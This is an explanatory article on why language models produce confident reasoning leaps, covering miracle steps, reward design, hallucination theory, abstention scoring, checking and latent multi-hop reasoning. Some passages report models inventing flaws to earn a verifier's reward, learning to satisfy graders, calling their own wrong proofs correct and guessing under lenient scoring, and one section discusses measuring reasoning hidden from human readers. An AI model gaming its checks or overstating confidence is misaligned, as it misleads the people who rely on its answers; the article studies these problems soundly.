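# Large Leaps in Language Model Reasoning and Whether They Can Be Trusted

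## What a leap in reasoning is, and what would make it reliable

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. People also use language models to reason, and the models often produce conclusions that go well beyond the arguments they have written down. Some of those conclusions are right and new. For example, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, used language models to help settle three open conjectures in the Langlands program, a central area of modern mathematics. Other conclusions are wrong but read just as well. Researchers study the difference mostly in mathematics, because a mathematical claim has a definite answer and other people can check it.

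The claims that n² + n is always even and that n² + n + 41 is always prime both hold for every whole number n from 0 to 39. The first is true for all whole numbers because n² + n equals n(n + 1), and one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. The second fails at n = 40, where the same factoring gives 40 × 41 + 41, which equals 41 × 41.

Leonhard Euler pointed out the run of forty primes in 1772. It occurs because no prime below 41 ever divides a value of the formula, as *A 60,000 digit prime number of the form x² + x + 41* (2012) notes. A number under 41² that is not prime must have a prime factor below 41, so every value under 1681 is prime. The forty successes are therefore evidence only that the values have no small prime factors, which does not guarantee primes from n = 40 on, where the values reach 1681. A similar pattern misled Pierre de Fermat, who had no doubt that 2^(2^m) + 1 is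 always prime because 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65537 are. Euler showed in *Observations on a certain theorem of Fermat* that the next number in the list, 4,294,967,297, is divisible by 641.

### Leaps, essential claims and fluent errors

A leap is a step from premises to a conclusion that leaves out reasoning a competent reader would need to accept it. "It held forty times, so it always holds" is a leap whether the property is evenness or primality. The missing reasoning exists only for evenness, where it takes one line, but the wording is the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from it whether the reasoning exists.

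An essential claim is a statement that an argument needs for its conclusion to follow. A fluent error is a wrong conclusion or argument written with the form and confidence of a right one. Many fluent errors consist of one false essential claim surrounded by a lot of correct reasoning.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, give a clear case. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-tier Google model, write proofs for questions from First Proof, a set of ten problems that mathematicians drew from their own unpublished research. One question asked whether a probability distribution from quantum field theory, when shifted in a certain way, still agrees with the original about which events have probability zero. The correct answer is no, but the model answered yes. Its proof began from the claim that the distribution agrees in this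 sense with a simpler, Gaussian one. That claim is false in three dimensions, which is what the question tested. The model called it "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", gave no proof or citation, and reasoned correctly from there.

All eight proofs in the audit rested on at least one unjustified essential claim. In four of them, a phrase such as "standard argument" signaled the gap. The other four were harder to catch because the model had applied a real theorem or formula where its conditions fail. Eight proofs from one mid-tier model are too few to estimate any rate, but they fit what mathematicians said after grading stronger systems on the same questions. Mohammed Abouzaid of the First Proof team remarked in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that one would almost say nobody who understood the words could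 make such mistakes. Command of the vocabulary is a fair sign of competence in a person, and readers are used to relying on it.

### How much the reader must supply

One natural measure of a leap's size is how much reasoning the reader has to supply. *Mind the Gap* (2025) formally defines a "Thought Leap" as a place in a solution where one or more steps are missing between two adjacent steps. The definition concerns completeness rather than truth, but it assumes that valid missing steps exist. It therefore covers the evenness leap but not the primality leap, because no valid steps lead from forty cases to all cases.

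*Learning What to Learn* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores the size of the gap between a reasoning step and what came before it. The aim was to turn a large model's solutions to grade-school maths problems into training examples that very small models could follow. For each step, a judge model receives the problem, the earlier steps and the step in question, and returns a "jumpiness" score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A score of 0 means that the step follows smoothly, 0.5 that some of the connecting reasoning is missing, and 1 that the step is almost disconnected from what came before. The judge must not consider whether the step is correct or fill in the missing reasoning itself. The paper also scores each step's importance by deleting it and having the judge rate how well the remaining chain still supports the answer, which is close to a test for essential claims.

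When an important step scored above 0.5 for jumpiness, the system filled in the missing reasoning. When He and colleagues turned this off, the average accuracy of a half-billion-parameter model across five benchmarks fell from 49.7% to 43.9%, so the score seems to identify gaps that matter to a learner. But this learner is a tiny language model, and a gap that is large for it may be trivial for a mathematician. The judge is also a language model, with its own biases. A judge that follows its instructions should also give the two forty-case leaps the same score. That is right for a measure of size, but it means that readers cannot decide from jumpiness alone whether to believe the conclusion.

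Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure something close to this, which they call "sufficiency". They remove the answer from a model's written reasoning, give the rest to a different model, and compare that model's answers with and without the original question. If seeing the question makes no difference, the reasoning counts as sufficient. They call this test permissive because reasoning can pass without containing every necessary step. A low score is more informative, because it means the reasoning was too vague to lead a reader to a definite answer.

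How much a writer may leave out also depends on the context. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) distinguishes critical errors in olympiad proofs, where a step is false or illogical, from justification gaps, where the argument for a step is insufficient. It acknowledges that a minor gap may just be a concise argument. Nie and colleagues similarly note that a slip nobody minds in a proof sketch could cause a serious accident in a production system.

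### Where a model's steps come from

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The first and longest stage of training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next in existing text. This training does not separately test whether a sentence follows logically from the ones before it.

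A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. Each step becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next one. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski (2023) argues that this helps because training text mostly connects closely related things. A model may see A discussed with B, and B with C, but hardly ever A with C. It then estimates C from A better by going through B than by guessing directly. Prystawski proved this for a simple chain of variables. In experiments with language models, intermediate steps helped only when the training data had this local structure.

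Training by reward comes later. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring solutions more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, describes the scoring for maths problems with a definite result. The model had to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, and a fixed rule checked whether it was correct. A further reward covered formatting. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) reports that DeepSeek trained a first version this way without worked examples, and that its responses grew longer and its answers improved during training.

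Training did not reward the model for sound steps between the question and the boxed answer. Yu and colleagues tested the effect of this on a three-billion-parameter model, using forty puzzle-like tasks. Rewarding answers alone improved accuracy, but on 17 of the tasks the written reasoning became less sufficient. Adding a reward for sufficient reasoning and for actually using it fixed much of this without reducing accuracy, so the defect comes from the trainers' choice of reward, which they can change.

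### True, supported, repeatable

People often confuse three questions about a leap in reasoning: whether the conclusion is true, whether the argument supports it, and whether anyone can rely on the model to do it again.

Final-answer accuracy is the share of problems with a correct final answer, so it measures truth regardless of the argument given. Proof correctness concerns support, and requires every step of a written argument to hold, as judged by an expert or by a proof checker such as Lean, a formal language and program that checks each step mechanically. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) graded proofs on a three-level scale: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal error or critical gap. A proof with a small leap therefore scores 0.5, and one with a large leap scores 0.

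Answers can be right much more often than the reasoning behind them is sound. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, collected right answers that a small model had reached by unsound reasoning. Their illustrations include inferring the evenness claim from n = 1, 2 and 3, and reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. They use "miracle steps" to mean places where the correct expression appears after muddled reasoning, with no derivation. They then tested stronger models on 32 questions and found unsound reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of the 25 from OpenAI's smaller o4-mini. These rates are not typical, because the questions were chosen as ones the small model had only ever got right by unsound reasoning, but they show that a strong model can also reach a right answer through a bad argument.

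Whether a model can repeat a successful leap depends on its method. A model that infers evenness from three cases reaches a true conclusion, but the same habit will sooner or later produce a false one. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) measured repeatability directly, outside mathematics, by running 19 models five times each on tasks that involve linked requests to web services. The best and worst models were seven points apart when a task counted as passed if any of the five runs succeeded, and 44 points apart when all five had to succeed. A single success is therefore weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed. This matters a great deal to someone who plans to use the next answer unchecked, but it hardly matters for a theorem, since a correct proof stays correct even if the model found it by luck.

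Such a person would also want the model to be well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About nine in ten of the claims that a well-calibrated model puts at 90% are true. Such a model can still be wrong often, as long as its confidence is correspondingly low. Rewarding a model for its final answers does not reliably produce calibration. *FABSVer* (2026), reviewing earlier work, reports that models trained this way tend to judge their own wrong solutions correct. Shao and colleagues found something similar when they had a model write a proof and assess it in one go. The model tended to call the proof correct even where a separately trained checker easily found flaws.

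### The arithmetic of chained steps

A leap often skips several steps, and the risk of error grows with the number skipped. If each of t steps holds with probability p, independently of the rest, all of them hold with probability p^t. Ten steps all hold 35% of the time if each is 90% reliable, and 82% of the time if each is 98% reliable. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that the probability of all steps holding falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. When p is already close to 1, small increases in p therefore allow much longer chains at the same overall reliability.

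| Reliability of each step | Chance that ten steps all hold | Length at which the chance falls below half |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 7 steps |
| 98% | 82% | 35 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 693 steps |

Assuming that steps fail independently is a strong simplification. If each step in a ten-step proof is right 90% of the time, the whole proof could be right anywhere from 0 to 90% of the time, depending on how the errors are distributed. The figure is 90% if the model grasps 90% of proofs completely and gets every step wrong in the rest. It is 0% if the model makes exactly one mistake in every proof, at a random step.

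In experiments, a model's errors depend on one another. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum and inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more wrong totals they inserted, the worse the models did on later turns, though models that wrote out a chain of thought first were largely unaffected. For a given overall error rate, this clustering means more errors in the runs that go wrong, but also more runs with no errors.

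Wan and colleagues tested the multiplication rule on chains of twenty linked subtasks. Multiplying the pass rates of the separate parts predicted a success rate of about 41%, but the models achieved 74%, excluding a small group of chains that no model passed. The design may explain part of this difference, because few of the later subtasks depended on earlier ones and an efficient run could finish in fewer than twenty requests. An error would do more damage in a proof where every lemma depends on the one before it.

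The formula also leaves out the correction of mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models long runs in which a system can notice and correct its mistakes, and finds that survival over a long run depends mainly on how often it does so. A model can likewise check its own proof by rereading it, as can a referee, but they can reread only the steps that are written down. If the mistake lies inside a leap, someone has to reconstruct the missing steps before they can find it.

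## Theory: why models state conclusions they have not established

Models often state a conclusion instead of admitting that they lack the reasoning for it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a two-part explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, where "hallucination" means a plausible falsehood and so covers most fluent errors. They argue that pretraining, the initial training on existing text, pushes a model towards some errors even if everything in that text is true. Later training and testing then fail to remove these errors because most tests give a blank answer no more credit than a wrong one.

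### From writing to classifying

The mathematical argument links writing valid text to recognising it. It splits a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E. It counts "I don't know" as valid and assumes that the training text contains no errors. In the recognition test, half the items come from the same source as the training text and half are errors picked at random from E. A language model can be used to classify these items because it gives every text a probability. Items with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in E, are classified as valid, and the rest as errors.

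Kalai and colleagues write err_iiv (for "is it valid") for the share of wrong verdicts, and err for the share of errors in what the model itself writes. They prove that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ is the difference between how often the model's own writing and real text land above the threshold. Suppose the model puts every error below the threshold, but also puts 30% of real text there. Real text is half the test, so err_iiv is 15%. If δ is zero, 30% of the model's own writing also falls below the threshold. Valid texts can make up only a little of that 30%, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors. The other kind of wrong verdict is an error rated above the threshold. The model writes each such error with probability above 1/|E|, but the error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it also adds at least twice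 as much to the model's error rate as to err_iiv.

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong answers than valid ones. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the term is about half a percentage point. On a true-or-false question the term is so large that the bound rules nothing out, and Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple-choice questions.

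The term δ is a weak measure of miscalibration, and pretraining should make it small. If δ were large, the model would fit the training text better if all the probabilities above the threshold were multiplied by one factor and the full distribution were rescaled to sum to 1. Training that has reached a local optimum has already made any such improvement.

### Facts without a pattern, and theorems with one

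The bound is strongest for facts that follow no pattern. If birthdays are random and independent, a model can't work out the ones it hasn't seen. Kalai and colleagues show that its error rate is then at least roughly the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once. The number of facts seen once helps estimate how many were never seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, which is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 for a hundred million.

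*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a second version of the paper, describes a case that this rule doesn't explain. Models have often invented references, even though researchers publicise their publications in many places, so few references should appear only once in the training data. The paper suggests that the cause is a poor model, meaning one that represents the facts badly even when the data contain them. An extreme example is a program that predicts each word from only the previous two. After "completely out of", it cannot use earlier words to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", so it errs at least half the time when both are equally common.

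Most mathematical errors seem closer to the poor-model case than to the birthday case. A model that has never seen n² + n + 41 at n = 40 can still work out that the value is not prime. Kalai and colleagues give a similar example, in which DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and found one. The general bound still covers such errors, but calculating a number from it requires knowing how well the best available model could classify them.

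Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. Using an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, they define "innovation" as a model's probability of producing statements outside its training data. If the training data are all true, every false statement a model produces must be new, so hallucination requires innovation. To show that innovation also leads to hallucination, they assume that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true given the data. If one unseen statement in a thousand is true, then on average 99.9% of the probability a model assigns to unseen statements falls on false ones. A larger training set does not prevent hallucination as long as the model keeps innovating.

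Every new mathematical result is an innovation in this sense, but reasoning can break the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely. For example, n² + n equals n(n + 1), and one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, so n² + n is even for every whole number n, including those that no text has ever mentioned. The theorem therefore applies to a model that produces new statements with no means of telling true from false. It does not show how far any real model is from that condition.

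Kalai and colleagues consider hallucination avoidable. A program could answer a fixed list of questions, use a calculator for arithmetic, and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated in their sense, because its output would not resemble the training text.

### When guessing pays

Declining to answer, or reporting that no solution was found, is called abstention. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p expects

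p − L(1 − p)

points from answering. This is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With no penalty, L = 0, and any chance of being right makes answering worthwhile. To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence t, set L = t/(1 − t). A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75% and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. (The 2025 paper misprints the middle penalty as 2.) The American SAT exam used to deduct a quarter of a point, as *Paper close reading*, a forum critique of the 2025 paper, recalls. That gives a threshold of 20%, which is the chance of guessing right among five options.

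Most tests of language models do not penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, graders following the instructions could still score it below a flawed answer. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and left the rest unanswered. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks first. If each wrong answer lost one point, o4-mini would score −56 points per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini about −5, so both would have done better by leaving every question blank.

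In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. They tested this on four frontier models with a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. When the questions did not mention scoring, the safeguard cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, which would discourage a developer from using it. When the questions stated a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.55. The other three models showed the same pattern. The experiment shows that the scoring rule determines which version of a model looks better, but it doesn't show how much of the models' guessing came from such rules.

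The incentive to guess is also weaker for proofs than for multiple choice. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a blind guess among listed options has a real chance of success, while guessing an open answer helps only if the model has some information about the answer. A random page of mathematics is almost never a proof, but a model trained on many proofs has some such information, so it can still gain by guessing when failed attempts are not penalised.

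*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, inability and incentive, but do not separate them by experiment. The difference matters because better scoring could help a model that has some sign that it is guessing, while a model with no such sign would keep making the same mistakes.

*Paper close reading*, which covers only the introduction of the paper it critiques, gives an example from algebra. A chatbot solving x² + 2x − 1 = 0 correctly reaches x + 1 = ±√2, but then writes x = 1 ± √2 instead of x = −1 ± √2. This counts as an error under the general bound, but the scoring argument does little to address it, because a penalty can't deter a model that is confident in a wrong step. The critique also suggests that graders are sometimes fooled, so training reinforces falsehoods the model could have avoided. The 2026 paper partly concedes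 this, noting that language models used as graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics.

Another question raised in the critique is why leading models hallucinate less than they used to while their benchmark scores keep rising. Kalai and colleagues accept that hallucination has fallen and attribute the decline to several techniques. Test scoring is therefore one influence on hallucination among others, and developers can evidently counteract it.

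### When the penalty becomes a training reward

The threshold rule describes how a rational test-taker behaves, but *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that training a model on the same rule can have a very different result. Suppose the model answers with probability s and abstains otherwise. Each training update changes its tendency to answer by an amount proportional to s(1 − s), which shrinks towards zero as the model stops answering. Trainers usually also pull the model back towards its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues prove that this pull shrinks by the same factor.

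If answering everything loses points on average, the early updates make the model answer less. When the decision to answer depends partly on something shared between questions, the model also stops answering questions it gets right. By then both forces are too weak to bring those answers back soon. The average reward rises towards zero throughout, so the training record looks like steady improvement. In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it took no more than ten updates under the rule for the model to stop answering questions it could still solve. The proofs cover a simplified class of models that excludes ordinary language models, so the claim about ordinary models depends on the experiments. In a single run with a larger model, the model eventually recovered.

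A common training method also changes the confidence threshold above which the model learns to answer. It compares several attempts at the same question and divides each reward by the spread of rewards in the group. If only one attempt is an answer and the rest are abstentions, this division cancels the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. A penalty of 4.5 should make the model answer only above 82% confidence, but in such groups it has the same effect as a penalty of 1, which lowers the threshold to 50%.

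Che and colleagues suggest making the model answer every training question and report a confidence c. The model receives an additional reward of 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward is highest on average when c equals the true chance of being right. Developers then choose the confidence threshold when they deploy the model. In the experiments, this method improved both accuracy and calibration, and the model answered more questions.

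### Rewarding answers, steps and whole proofs

A reward affects how a model argues as well as whether it answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a reward for the final answer alone an outcome reward. If a model attempts the evenness question twice, once by factoring n² + n and once by trying three cases, both attempts earn the full reward, and training makes both methods more likely. Training discourages the second method only if the training problems include some on which it fails.

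Mang and colleagues investigated the source of "miracle steps", where a correct expression follows muddled reasoning. They had a four-billion-parameter model answer without reasoning and examined its 64 most likely answers to each problem. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It was among them for 83% of the problems on which the model had produced miracle steps, compared with 63% of those on which its solutions were unsound in other ways. The researchers conclude that the model has probably memorised some answers and jumps to them when its derivation fails. A reward based only on the final answer is the same whether the model jumped to that answer or derived it.

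Other evidence suggests that right answers with invalid reasoning can be rare. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found very few on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and attributes this to the many possible answers. But when models chose the better of two responses, where a random guess is right half the time, they often chose correctly and gave flawed reasons. Outcome rewards are therefore riskiest where a wrong method can easily reach the right answer, whether by luck or from memory.

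A process reward scores the intermediate steps. It can tell the model which step went wrong, but someone has to supply the step scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that these are harder to collect, and easier for a model to exploit when they are badly specified. Results so far are mixed:

- *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) found a gap of about ten points between process and outcome rewards in a half-billion-parameter model, with process rewards improving accuracy. The test had 45 problems and each method had one training run, so the gap amounts to four or five problems.
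- *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes trying many kinds of step reward on models of three sizes, including scores from a language model and from fixed rules. None helped, and a plausible reward for linear algebra did not suit logic.
- *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that step scores can reward fluent reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. Its method removes the general advantage that such attempts get from their step scores and uses the scores only for relative comparison. This improved results on several mathematics benchmarks.

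Trainers can also reward the whole solution. Mang and colleagues had a grading model score each solution against a marking scheme specific to the problem. They counted a problem from the AIME 2024 competition as solved if any of 1,024 attempts had both a right answer and sound reasoning. Training on this reward raised the share solved to 62.6%, from 26.7% under outcome rewards, and reduced miracle steps by 71%.

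Shao and colleagues rewarded proofs that have no final answer to check. Mathematicians scored sample proofs, and a model called the verifier learned to predict their scores. The verifier could get full reward for the right score while inventing the flaws it listed, so they trained another model to check whether the criticisms were real. After they added this model's judgments to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's criticisms, as measured by the same checking model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

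The model that wrote the proofs also had to assess them. Its reward gave a weight of 0.76 to the proof's score and 0.24 to an accurate self-assessment. A wrong proof can therefore earn 0.24 if the model labels it wrong, but earns nothing if the model labels it correct. If a finished proof is either fully right or fully wrong, with probability p of being right, calling it right earns p on average and calling it wrong earns 0.76p + 0.24(1 − p). Calling it right earns more when p is above one half, so this reward has the same threshold as a penalty of 1. Although the reward favours honest assessment, it also favours declaring a proof correct at 51% confidence.

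After many rounds of checking and revising its proofs, the resulting system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to expert graders. On problems it did not fully solve, it usually identified the real defects in its own proofs. Rewarding whole proofs can produce strong work, but the model learns to satisfy the verifier, so training does not correct errors that the verifier misses.

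### What survives a check

A good check can still leave many errors if most attempts are wrong. Suppose a system attempts 1,000 problems and writes 100 correct proofs and 900 wrong ones. If a check accepts 95% of the correct proofs and 5% of the wrong ones, it accepts 95 correct proofs and 45 wrong ones. Those 45 are called false acceptances, and they make up about a third of the 140 accepted proofs.

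The same check gives very different results on easier and harder problems:

| Correct proofs among 1,000 | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 5% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 84% |

Open problems are likely to belong near the bottom of the table, so a check that works well on exam questions may be much less useful on research problems. If the check works by reading the proofs, the wrong proofs that pass are the ones that look most like correct proofs.

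A second check with the same error rates would leave about 90 correct proofs and 2 wrong ones, if its mistakes were unrelated to the first check's. But if the 45 wrong proofs passed because they share a kind of flaw that both checks miss, the second check would remove none of them.

Repeated attempts let more false proofs through. Suppose the system cannot solve 900 of the problems but writes twenty wrong proofs for each, and every proof has an independent 5% chance of passing. For each problem, the chance that at least one proof passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The system would then present false proofs for about 577 problems and correct proofs for at most 100.

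### From bounds to error rates

These arguments cannot establish how often present models err. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the 2025 paper, Vempala described the work as "entirely theoretical". The experiments in the 2026 version test the effect of scoring rules, not the bound itself. The bound concerns models straight after pretraining, when δ should be small. Kalai and colleagues expect later training to make a good model poorly calibrated in this sense, because it should no longer reproduce the errors that pretraining favours. If δ is large, the lower bound can fall below zero, where it does not rule out any error rate. For proofs that pass a check, the error rate depends on the share of attempts that are correct and the check's two acceptance rates, which people have to measure for each model, check and kind of problem.

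## Experiments on unwritten steps and on abandoning the obvious answer

When a model's text leaves out a step, the model may have worked that step out internally, or it may have remembered or guessed the result. Latent reasoning is inference that a model carries out without writing it down. Researchers measure it by making the model answer immediately, with no chain of thought.

### Two-hop questions

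A two-hop question needs two facts, linked by an intermediate answer that the question does not mention. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, gives the example of asking which element's atomic number equals the age at which the inventor Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A model allowed to write only the element's name has to work out the number 86 and use it without writing it down.

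A model can also reach the right answer by a shortcut. In their 2024 paper *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues discuss a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" without first working out that the year was 1984. The actress and the country may often appear together in the training text, and the United States is a reasonable guess for any question about Olympic hosts. Yang and colleagues left out questions whose first and last items might have appeared together during training.

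In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni and colleagues (2024) trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts so that they could not answer from memorized examples. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. A model can therefore know two facts and still be unable to combine them without writing out its reasoning. Greenblatt notes, however, that models seem much worse at combining facts learned in this kind of late training than facts learned in pretraining. Tests that use invented facts may therefore understate what a model can do with its ordinary knowledge.

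Greenblatt went back to real facts and took other precautions. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%, and the facts in each question have little to do with one another. Each link also had to require some recall. Writers so often introduce Andrew Johnson as the 17th US president that a model may treat "17th US president" as another name for him, so asking for the 17th president's birthday would be closer to a one-hop question.

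| Model | Two-hop questions right | Three-hop questions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. The Gemini scores are somewhat less certain because users can't turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt supplied the opening of Gemini's reply to discourage reasoning, and marked any reply that contained reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt estimates a slightly under 10% chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated Gemini's scores.

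Lack of knowledge does not explain the failures. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single hops right, so it should know both facts in a two-hop question more than 99% of the time. It also got 96.8% of the full questions right when it could reason in writing. Without written reasoning, it did worse than Opus 4. Greenblatt then put lookup tables for every hop into the prompt, so that the model only had to match entries, and repeated the tables and the question. Opus 4.5 now answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than three quarters of the four-hop ones. The model seems able to chain steps internally, but seems to have trouble using a result it has just computed to recall another fact from memory.

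Some chains have become easy for models. In January 2023, Leo Gao hypothesised that future models would continue to struggle with combining facts in this way, and proposed two test questions. The first asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which Euler died, which is 92 + 76, or 168. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered it correctly 128 times out of 128. The second, harder question asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, which is lead (76 + 6 = 82). Gemini 3 Pro got it right 80% of the time under the best conditions, while Opus 4.5 got it wrong every time. Both models could do the addition, so the extra step from a number to an element's name made the difference.

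### Room to compute

For the scores in the table, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler after each question, before the model answered. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop ones.

The filler gives the model more positions at which to compute, even though it contains no information about the question. A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and every position after the question can draw on the question, so extra positions allow more computation in parallel. Filler is a poor substitute for written steps, because a written step goes back in at the first layer as new input, and the model can then start another full pass from a result it already has.

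Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns this difference into a measure, following a 2026 definition by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. The measure is the length of the longest path through a model's computation that does not pass through anything people can read, such as the tokens of a chain of thought. A model with a longer path could do more consecutive reasoning that people cannot read. Redwood Research proposes that AI companies use the measure to disclose how much of this reasoning their model designs allow.

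The same effect appears in mathematics, but it is smaller. In an earlier post, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Greenblatt tested models on 907 mostly easy competition problems. Opus 4.5 solved 45% when answering immediately, and 51% with filler tokens or with the problem repeated five times. It correctly counted the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (105), but not the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11 (8). With written reasoning, it solved 90.6% of the problems.

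Greenblatt assembled this set because the well-known ones were unusable. On older public competition problems, Opus 4.5 immediately gave the right answer 80% to 90% of the time, and did no worse on hard problems than on easy ones. A model working out the answers would do worse on hard problems, so these problems or their solutions had probably appeared in its training data, which is called contamination. On the new set, its success rate fell smoothly as the problems got harder. Memory alone would not produce that pattern, though some contamination may remain.

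Unwritten reasoning can also be approximately right. Gemini 3 Pro had to add six numbers from memory, such as the ages at which composers died. The typical total was 288, and its answer was within 10 of the correct total about three quarters of the time. That accuracy is impressive for an estimate but no use for an exact calculation in a proof.

These experiments establish that a model can compute a step without writing it down. But the best models of late 2025 can chain only two or three hops this way. When one of those models omits a page of argument and has written nothing else first, latent reasoning this short is a poor explanation of how it reached its conclusion.

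### Removing steps from a written solution

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) deleted steps from correct solutions. They gave 13 models partly written solutions to grade-school maths problems, 100 for each kind of change, and measured how often the models finished with the right answer. In one problem, John has a weight bench that can hold 1,000 pounds. He wants to stay 20% under the maximum, and his own 250 pounds count towards the load. The full solution works out that 20% is 200 pounds, subtracts it to leave 800, and subtracts 250 to leave 550 for the bar. The shortened version went straight from the 200 to "Therefore, the answer is:".

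Average accuracy fell by only about two percentage points, from 95.2% to 93.0%, and nine of the models showed no drop. The largest drop was 15 points, from 78% to 63%, for the three-billion-parameter Ministral 3B. Ministral 8B dropped 10 points. Aravindan and Kejriwal take this as a sign that larger models have stronger implicit reasoning and can fill in missing steps, while smaller ones depend more on the written steps.

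The models could write the missing steps after the prompt, and in one published example Claude Haiku 4.5 did. In another, Ministral 3B guessed. Memory may also have helped, because the problems come from GSM8K, which has been public since 2021. A small loss therefore shows that a model can recover from a gap in the text it receives, but not that it filled the gap internally.

False steps reduced accuracy far more than missing ones. When Aravindan and Kejriwal changed the result of one equation, average accuracy fell by 18 points. Google's small Gemma 3 4B lost nothing from deleted steps but 56 points from false ones. In a problem about buttons, the altered solution included the false equation 42 + 14 = 54, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini took half of 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. Gemini 3 Flash identified a similar mistake in another problem as a typo and recalculated. A capable model can work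 out a missing step, but if it doesn't check a false equation that the solution depends on, correct arithmetic from there on produces a fluent but wrong answer.

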